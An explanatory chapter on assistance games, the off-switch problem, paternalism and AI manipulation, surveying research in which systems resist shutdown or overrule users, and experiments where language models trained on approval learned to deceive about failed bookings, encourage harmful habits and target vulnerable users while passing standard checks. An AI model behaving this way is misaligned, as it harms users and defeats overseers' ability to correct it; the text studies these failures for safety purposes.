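In an assistance game, a person and an assistant work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a two-player game with identical payoffs. The shared reward depends on a quantity, θ, that is hidden from the assistant. In the calendar example, θ could be how much each meeting matters to the user. The assistant starts with a prior over θ and treats whatever the user does, including refusing a proposal, as evidence about it.

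In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the system only observes the person, but in an assistance game the person may act partly to inform the assistant, for example by moving one meeting herself to show how she wants the others handled. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the central difficulty is that the most informative action may not be the most useful one.

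*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant that interprets a user's actions as if she were working alone can remain uncertain about her goal even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose she has a team meeting and a client meeting, and declines the team meeting. If she cares most about her client, this is her only sensible choice. If she just wants a shorter day, she could decline either meeting, so she picks this one half the time. If the assistant initially considers the two goals equally likely, her choice raises the probability of the first to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. Greater skill would not raise it further, but a more informative action or an explanation could.

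### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a system that is uncertain about a person's goal would let her stop it. In their game, a robot can take an action without giving the person a chance to intervene; announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

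A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. But a robot that is unsure whether an action would help or harm a person can have a reason to let her decide. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it would help her and stops it when it would harm her. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse for the robot than acting at once, and it is better whenever the robot gives some probability to both cases, even if it is highly confident that the action is good. The same reasoning shows that free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

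The argument works only if her choice depends on U. A robot gains nothing by waiting for a switch that goes off at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because there is little doubt about what the car should do and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

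### How estimated competence decides the matter

Suppose moving the call would save the user an hour with probability 0.9 and waste two hours of her time with probability 0.1. Moving it without asking saves 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 hours on average. Deferring to a user who never errs saves 0.9 hours on average, because she allows every good move and stops every bad one.

Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the move is good or bad. Deferring to her is then worth:

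0.9 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 2 × ε = 0.9 − 1.1ε

This is more than 0.7 only if ε is below 0.2 / 1.1, or about 0.18.

| Estimated ε | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 hours | 0.70 hours | Defers |
| 0.05 | 0.85 hours | 0.70 hours | Defers |
| 0.18 | 0.70 hours | 0.70 hours | Either |
| 0.30 | 0.57 hours | 0.70 hours | Overrules her |

A system that underestimates a user's ability will therefore decide to overrule her. If her true ε is 0.05 but the system puts it at 0.30, it will move the call without asking, which loses her nearly nine minutes on average. It will also make every harmful move, although she would have stopped 95% of them.

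The estimate of ε also determines how the system interprets a refusal. If the system puts ε at 0.05, her refusal raises the probability that the move is harmful from 10% to 68%, and the system should drop the idea. If it puts ε at 0.30, the probability rises only to 21%, so the move still looks worthwhile and her objection looks like a mistake.

Overconfidence about the user's goal has a similar effect. If the system put the probability of a good move at 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would defer only to a user who erred less than 2% of the time.

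Such errors can last, because a system that never asks the user gets no evidence that she judges well. They are also easy to make. In the menu study, for example, participant S8's caution may have been mistaken for a poor memory.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar balance for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

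Here s is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices closely follow what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose on average if she overrode it as often but at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

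### Obedience when the user model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers what a person values from a series of orders and may then disobey. They proved that, if its model of the person is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the person sometimes errs. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person, so it must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage.

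They then examined what happens when the robot's model is wrong, for example about how reliable the person is. This error makes no difference to a robot that picks the values under which her orders are most probable, because, as with the Reply all button, the assumed reliability affects how strong her preferences seem but not which action is best. It does affect a robot that also uses a prior, because the assumed reliability determines how much her orders count against the prior. The calendar assistant starts with a prior of 0.9 that the move is good, so its estimate of ε matters.

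Leaving out something the person cares about is more damaging. Suppose a travel assistant's model assumes that people care only about making journeys cheap and short. A wheelchair user orders a slower, more expensive train because the station has a lift. Under the model, that can't be the best choice, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books the faster train. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

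In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how an error in the reward formula can remove a system's reason to defer. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. If θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50 to the person, but the faulty system scores it at 54.

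The faulty system is uncertain about θ and treats her orders as evidence about it. But it scores the risky action at 2 or 54, both higher than 1, so whatever it learned about θ, it would not obey an order to take the safe action or shut down. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and outweighs everything she can gain in the others. Behaviour alone can't rule out such a reversal of a person's preferences (see "Why behaviour alone does not separate intent from ability").

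### Ways to preserve deference

One reply is to make the system uncertain about more things. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty. But uncertainty isn't always enough. The system in Carey's example would have to doubt the reward formula itself, and he argues that reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values is far beyond what a computer can do. Too much uncertainty also makes a system less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

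An uncertain system might also prefer to learn in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. For instance, the calendar assistant could read the client's emails instead of asking the user. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences.

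Another reply is to check whether the robot's model fits. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while calculating how often it would have obeyed if it had followed its model. If it would have disobeyed many of them, it kept obeying from then on. In simulations, this improved results when the model lacked relevant features and did no lasting harm when it didn't.

Carey objects that some errors pass this test. Suppose a system records a better action and a worse one as the same action. In its records, the person chooses that action every time, so the system predicts her orders perfectly, but when it takes over, it always performs the worse version.

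Designers can instead make deference a fixed rule that doesn't depend on what the system infers. If the system in Carey's example must shut down when told to, the person orders the safe action and shuts down any system that disobeys. Out of every ten systems, she gets 1 from each of the nine that work and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9.

The rule fails if the system can avoid the situations in which she can stop it. Carey considers rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward makes even systems that work correctly shut themselves down, and a reward equal to what the system would otherwise have received fails if the system gains even slightly from avoiding the switch. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves in three theorems that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, which suggests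 that the difficulty is general. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

For ordinary software this is much easier, since an operating system can close a calendar program whatever the program has calculated. But software that follows a fixed rule of deferring also obeys people who judge badly. If the calendar user's ε is 0.30, always deferring to her loses 0.13 hours, about eight minutes, per decision. Milli and colleagues conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

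### When the user lacks information

A user with excellent judgement can still be wrong if she doesn't know what the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

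| Her computer | Value of running code for 1.0 | Value of running code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks whether to run the code, the user's best policy is to agree only if she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since that does little harm at worst. Under the best plan, then, the assistant should sometimes act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

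But if the assistant could tell her which version the code was for, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without loss. However, they also found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, led the assistant to defer less.

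### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games used small grids and about ten possible goals at most. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in Minecraft, a block-building game. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. They share a score, which rises by one point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and falls by one point each time either does so incorrectly.

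AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions by the person and the assistant, and chooses the assistant's next action. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together, built at most 7%.

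The researchers also needed simulated users to train the assistant with. They recorded five people building houses and compared several models with them.

| Simulated user | House completed after 5 minutes | House completed after 20 minutes | Error in predicting people's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 96% | 100% | 12.23 |
| Imitates people | 17% | 71% | 1.89 |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 44% | 91% | 1.98 |
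| Real people | 42% | 95% | – |

The first model greatly overestimated people's ability and was one of the two that produced the least helpful assistants. Overestimating users can therefore also make a system's help worse. The main tests used the third model. With an assistant trained on it, the simulated user needed 179 building actions instead of 245.

Sixteen people then built a house once for practice. They built it again alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and several were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

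This shows that an assistant can use corrections as evidence about a complex goal, but not that it can tell when a correction is mistaken, since the participants could see the plan and had little reason to be wrong about the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that in a variant that rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language models, with goals written as sentences. Its tests deliberately give the assistant an inaccurate model of the simulated user, as any real assistant would have.

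### When overriding a choice is justified

A correct estimate of a user's ability doesn't settle whether a system may overrule her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2005) defines paternalism as interfering with someone against their will, on the grounds that the person will be better off or protected from harm. An assistant that moves the Tokyo call after the user has refused would fit this definition, but one that stops her from emailing a colleague's medical records to the client would not, because it protects the colleague.

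*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) distinguishes soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a person has not chosen in a substantially voluntary way, from hard paternalism, which can also override a voluntary choice. John Stuart Mill gives a classic case in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time and the danger is uncertain, Mill thinks the bystander should only warn him.

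A user who has mixed up the time zones is in a similar position, since she never chose to miss a meeting. The assistant can show both meetings in her local time and ask again. If she still refuses, she is less likely to be confused, and a soft paternalist would have little reason to interfere further.

Limited ability justifies interference only in the decisions it affects. Someone who forgets where commands are may be an excellent judge of which client to see. An odd route through an imaginary supermarket isn't evidence that a person can't decide how to spend her money. A system that reduced such observations to one general competence score would overrule people in matters they understand well.

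Hard paternalism is more controversial. Suppose a user wants to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, and her banking app correctly estimates an 80% chance that it will fail. She understands the estimate and still wants to invest. Arneson gives the basic argument for stopping her, which is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. The argument is most persuasive when the harm is severe and permanent and the restriction is minor, as with seat belt laws.

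A practical objection is that a policy of allowing interventions may do more harm than good, even if some of them help. Suppose that 90 of 100 calendar users have an ε of 0.05 and the other ten have an ε of 0.30, and that a test of competence classifies 80% of each group correctly. An assistant that overruled everyone who failed the test would overrule eight people who judge badly, saving them about one hour in total per decision. It would also overrule 18 who judge well, losing them 2.6 hours, so always deferring would be better. A well-calibrated assistant would defer even to those who fail the test, because most of them are competent.

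The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism under certain conditions, lists other standard objections to it. People may judge their own interests better than a distant authority can. They also develop by making choices, so a system that always corrected the user's time zones might stop her from learning to get them right. And a power introduced for serious mistakes may gradually extend to trivial ones. A designer could answer these objections with better estimates, help that teaches, and strict limits on when the system may intervene.

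Some object that paternalism violates a right to autonomy. As Arneson explains, this objection holds whether or not the consequences are good, so better estimates can't answer it. On this view, the app should let the user invest in the restaurant even if she will certainly regret it. Representing the right as a penalty for overruling her would not protect it, because a large enough benefit would always outweigh the penalty. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds arguments in Mill from both consequences and the value of free choice. He thinks the first can establish only a presumption against interference, and that even the second permits some paternalism.

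Consent can make a restriction easier to justify. A user might set her phone to block a video app after midnight, knowing she will want to use it then. When she tries to open it, the block goes against what she wants now but follows her earlier decision. Because she set it up herself and can remove it the next morning, the decision remains hers.

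## Exploiting and changing the people who are modelled

A user might block a video app after midnight because she finds it hard to resist when she is tired. The app's maker could infer this difficulty from her viewing times, then either mute the app's notifications at midnight or send its most tempting one at five past midnight. Only the second use exploits her, although the estimate is equally accurate in both cases.

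A system exploits someone when it uses an estimate of her weakness against her interests, and adapts to her when it uses an estimate, even of a weakness, to serve them. Rational persuasion may go against what she wants at the moment, but it works by giving her reasons to weigh.

| Use of the estimate | What the app does at midnight | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Mutes its notifications | It makes her own decision easier to keep |
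| Persuasion by reasons | Tells her, truthfully, that a film on her list leaves the service tomorrow | She judges that the film is worth an hour's sleep |
| Exploitation | Sends a clip that stops at a cliffhanger | She is too tired to resist |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between rational persuasion and manipulation, which gets around a person's ability to reason. It treats the attempt to manipulate her as a harm in itself, because it bypasses her judgement even if she goes to sleep anyway. A second harm occurs if the attempt changes what she believes or does in a way that leaves her worse off. In experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so a company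 can't judge the damage by counting manipulative phrases.

A system can also treat vulnerable people badly without exploiting them. For example, some models gave less accurate answers to less educated users (see "What language models infer about the person they talk to"), but those answers did not steer the users towards anything.

### Training a model on users' approval

Exploitation can happen without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Chatbot companies have good reasons to train on real users' approval, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free to collect and reflect what customers like.

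In four settings, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model simulated the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained Llama to produce more conversations like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones, and repeated the cycle.

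| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk her out of it |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers, so that she is more likely to try it |
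| Politics | Asks a question that reveals her views | Agree with her, however extreme the views |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her how to avoid being caught. The larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

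### Finding the vulnerable 2%

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many real people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement in a habit they want to break. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The other users, whose notes suggested that they made their own decisions, rewarded good advice.

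Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else appropriately. An example with invented ratings shows why training produces this behaviour.

| The model's behaviour | Rating from a vulnerable user | Rating from anyone else | Average when 2% are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
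| Harmful with everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Harmful only with vulnerable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting gets the highest average, so a training method that searches well enough will find it. But the average rises by only 0.1, which a company watching overall satisfaction would hardly notice.

The model could learn to target vulnerable users even without notes that described them as gullible. In further tests, half of the users were vulnerable. When the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target them faster than it had with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable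 users and 20% of those with the rest.

Those last percentages would probably be different if vulnerable users were rare. With the invented ratings, a harmful reply gains 5 points from a vulnerable user and loses 6 from anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is vulnerable is above 6/11, or about 55%. If half of all users are vulnerable, a clue that is slightly more common among them is enough to pass that threshold, but if only 2% are, the clue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users. The notes about gullibility were that strong a clue, but real conversations may seldom contain one.

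### Why average checks missed it

The researchers ran the trained models on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained only with vulnerable users. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before training. The tests use items such as quiz questions, poems to comment on and unfinished sentences. None resembles a message from a dependent user with a gambling problem, so the tests don't trigger the behaviour.

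Reading a random sample of conversations is better but can still miss harmful ones. If 2% are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 36% chance of seeing none. A company would do better to sample by type of user, or to look for cases where the model answers similar questions differently.

A language model used as a judge could detect the open encouragement in the therapy and politics settings, but often missed the subtler steering in the other two. This check also requires conversations similar to those used in training, which outside testers usually don't have.

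The trained model's written reasoning was also unreliable as a warning of harmful advice. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying, the reasoning almost always justified such advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had said.

### How well the remedies worked

One remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

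The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter led the model to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter was instructed to count hiding an error from the user as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. Users who are talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking tool failed, while those who are falsely told they have a ticket will find out when they try to travel.

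### What simulated users can establish

The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeting when some users reward harmful replies and something reveals who they are. It can't show how many real people would reward such replies, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward encouragement. They also call some details unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that reliably lead to a good experience.

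Real users would also behave in ways that the simulated ones could not. A gambler who loses her savings might come back angry, and her family might complain. Most of the training conversations were only one or two turns long, so training did not include these consequences. A company that trained on ratings given a month later might see less exploitation by its model, though it would still get no ratings from people who had stopped using the service.

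An experiment in which a chatbot learned to encourage real addictions would be unethical, and Williams and colleagues add that it would be expensive. They point instead to a study with people by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that training on human feedback can teach models to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right. That study used ordinary factual and programming questions, and paid evaluators are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them. It supports the claim that models learn to mislead real people, but doesn't show that they single out vulnerable ones.

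### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that caused a related problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

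The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory did so in general. These were the company's own early assessments, and it didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

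The checks failed much as they had in the simulations. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

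OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users. The flattery was so widespread that the public noticed it within days. If the update had flattered only one user in fifty, the company would have had far fewer complaints to act on.

### Does personal information make persuasion stronger?

A system that knows a user's age, politics or personality could in principle choose the arguments most likely to persuade her. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this with 900 people, who each spent ten minutes debating a social or political question online with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table compares participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards.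 The baseline is a human opponent who did not receive these facts.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% is the combined effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving it the facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect, an increase of about 49% (1.812 / 1.219). The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave the interval as −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07) in *Author Correction* and withdrew the claim that the experiment had shown an advantage over GPT-4 without the facts.

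Other researchers have repeated the larger figure, 81.2%, as if it measured the effect of personalisation alone. For example, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and gives this as the reason for personalising all the AI-written messages in its experiment.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation had a small effect. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on these and on details such as age and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation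 method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The two results are compatible. Salvi and colleagues' corrected interval includes both no effect and a very large one, while the larger study makes a large average effect unlikely in the conversations it tested. The larger study's comparison group may also have had some personalisation, since any chatbot can respond to what a person says during a conversation.

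AI can be a strong persuader without personal data. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only matched debaters who had practised against it. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information more quickly.

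Smaller studies give mixed results. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky in which AI-written political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality, though the effect on each person was small. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Like the maker of a helpful system, a persuader may therefore do better to ignore an unreliable user model.

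The largest recent effect comes from signals that people can't easily hide. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In two of each person's four conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer how they felt and adapt its tone. In the first two conversations, before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all four conversations, including those in which they knew, their opinions moved 0.57 points further when it had the measurements.

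The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's feelings correctly. The version with the measurements also had extra instructions and asked fewer questions, so it may just have sounded more certain. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would show whether the real signals mattered. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, that version's advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the drop. Disclosure didn't clearly reduce the effect on opinions, though a study of 24 people could easily miss a reduction.

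All these figures are averages, which can hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean everyone moved by 0.43 points, or that 2% of people moved by 21.5 points and nobody else moved. Nothing in the results suggests the second pattern, but a test for exploitation would have to look for it. The test would also have to give the system information about people's weaknesses, such as debt or loneliness, rather than just their age and political party.

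### When a system changes what it measures

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot exploited flaws in how users gave feedback. A system can also change what a user wants, and its later measurements of those wants will then be accurate. For example, a news app might show a user political quarrels instead of local news for a month, and so give her a taste for quarrels.

| | Monthly value to her at the start | Monthly value after a month of quarrels |
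|---|---|---|
| Local news | 6 | 3 |
| Political quarrels | 4 | 9 |

An app that plans one month ahead shows a user local news, because local news scores 6 that month and quarrels score 4. An app that plans a year ahead shows her quarrels, because their score rises to 9 after the first month. Quarrels then total 4 + 11 × 9 = 103 over the year, compared with 12 × 6 = 72 for local news. The app judges her correctly throughout, and by December she really does prefer quarrels, as her ratings confirm.

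Whether the app has served her depends on which preferences count. By her values in January, a year of quarrels is worth 48 and a year of local news 72. By her later values, quarrels are worth 108 and local news 36. As with the doughnut shop in "Why behaviour alone does not separate intent from ability", no record of her behaviour can settle which preferences count, because the choice is normative.

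In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and other researchers modelled a person's preferences as a reward function that can change, partly in response to an AI system's actions. A system that assumes these preferences are fixed may be rewarded for influencing them in ways the person wouldn't want. The researchers compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change, and found that each either permitted unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

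Shortening the planning horizon removes the news app's incentive to change its user, but it doesn't prevent harm in every system. The therapy chatbot caused harm in single-turn conversations because it ignored what happened later. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns and found not much more harm than with one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective with better methods.

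A rule against influencing preferences would also forbid changes that people want. Someone who asks a music service to help her learn to like opera, or a chatbot to help her lose her taste for cigarettes, has chosen the change in advance. The news reader never chose hers, so an app could ask whether she wants more of a certain kind of story before it starts showing her more.

A system can also create false evidence without changing anyone's preferences, as the experts in the Lumière study did when volunteers tried the features the experts had recommended. Temporarily restoring the old mix of news would help to show whether the app has changed the user's taste or only prompted her behaviour. If her interest in quarrels fades at once, the app was measuring the effect of its own prompting, but if it lasts, her taste may have changed.

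### People who steer the system

People who know that a system is modelling them may act partly to influence it. A user who enjoys thrillers might avoid clicking on one because she doesn't want her recommendations to fill up with them. Her behaviour then reflects both what she likes and what she thinks the system will do.

When users hold back from clicking, ignoring a recommendation becomes weaker evidence about their tastes. Suppose there is an even chance that a user likes thrillers, and that people click on a recommended thriller with probability 0.6 if they like the genre and 0.1 if they don't. If she ignores it, the probability that she likes thrillers falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. But if people who like thrillers hold back and click only 20% of the time, the probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%, so ignoring the film is almost no evidence either way. A system that keeps using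 the old likelihoods will wrongly conclude that she has lost interest in thrillers.

The designer can estimate new likelihoods from recent behaviour, but users may then adapt again. For instance, a shop might offer discounts to customers who hesitate before paying, because hesitation used to indicate doubt about the price. Once customers learn this, those who would have paid in full hesitate too, and hesitation no longer distinguishes them from customers who doubt the price. Signals stay useful longest when they are hard to fake or when nobody has a reason to fake them.

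When users steer a system, both often benefit, as in assistance games. A separate control, such as a button marked "fewer like this", lets a user influence future recommendations without distorting the evidence from what she watches.

Williams and colleagues warn that users could deliberately reward dangerous replies, or train a chatbot through its memory to behave harmfully only with users who share their profile. This behaviour would look like a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker has planted in a model. It could also develop by accident, if a lonely user kept rewarding a chatbot for agreeing that her friends were against her.

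### The European bans on manipulation and exploitation

The European Union's AI Act has two bans that bear directly on these practices. Both have applied since February 2025.

| | Manipulation | Exploiting a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Techniques that work below a person's awareness, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Use of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
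| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts it |
| Harm | Significant harm, which has happened or is reasonably likely | The same |

Either ban can apply to a system that distorts behaviour, even if that is not its objective. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial and can build up over time. Ordinary advertising that obeys other laws does not in itself count as manipulation.

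The midnight notification would probably be legal. Tiredness isn't among the listed vulnerabilities, and one lost hour of sleep isn't significant harm. The case against the app would be stronger if it kept a teenager awake for months, because her vulnerability would be due to her age and the harm would accumulate.

The therapy chatbot is a harder case. Gullibility isn't on the list either, so the second ban might protect a user who is deep in debt but not one who is merely too trusting. The first ban has no such list, but it requires techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and a company that merely trained its model on thumbs-up clicks could argue that it had no such purpose. But the ban also covers distortion that is only an effect of the techniques. The second ban depends on what makes people vulnerable, not how the system finds them, so a chatbot that picked out vulnerable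 people by their favourite colour could still fall under it.

National authorities enforce these bans. Since August 2025, the Act has provided for fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

The harm requirement makes the bans difficult to apply before a product's release. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they measure smaller changes in belief and behaviour, and how often a model attempts manipulation. They add that harms too small to be significant for one person may still be serious across a society. After release, an authority could look for significant harm in real conversations, but if the system targets one user in fifty, the authority would need those users' records rather than a company-wide average.
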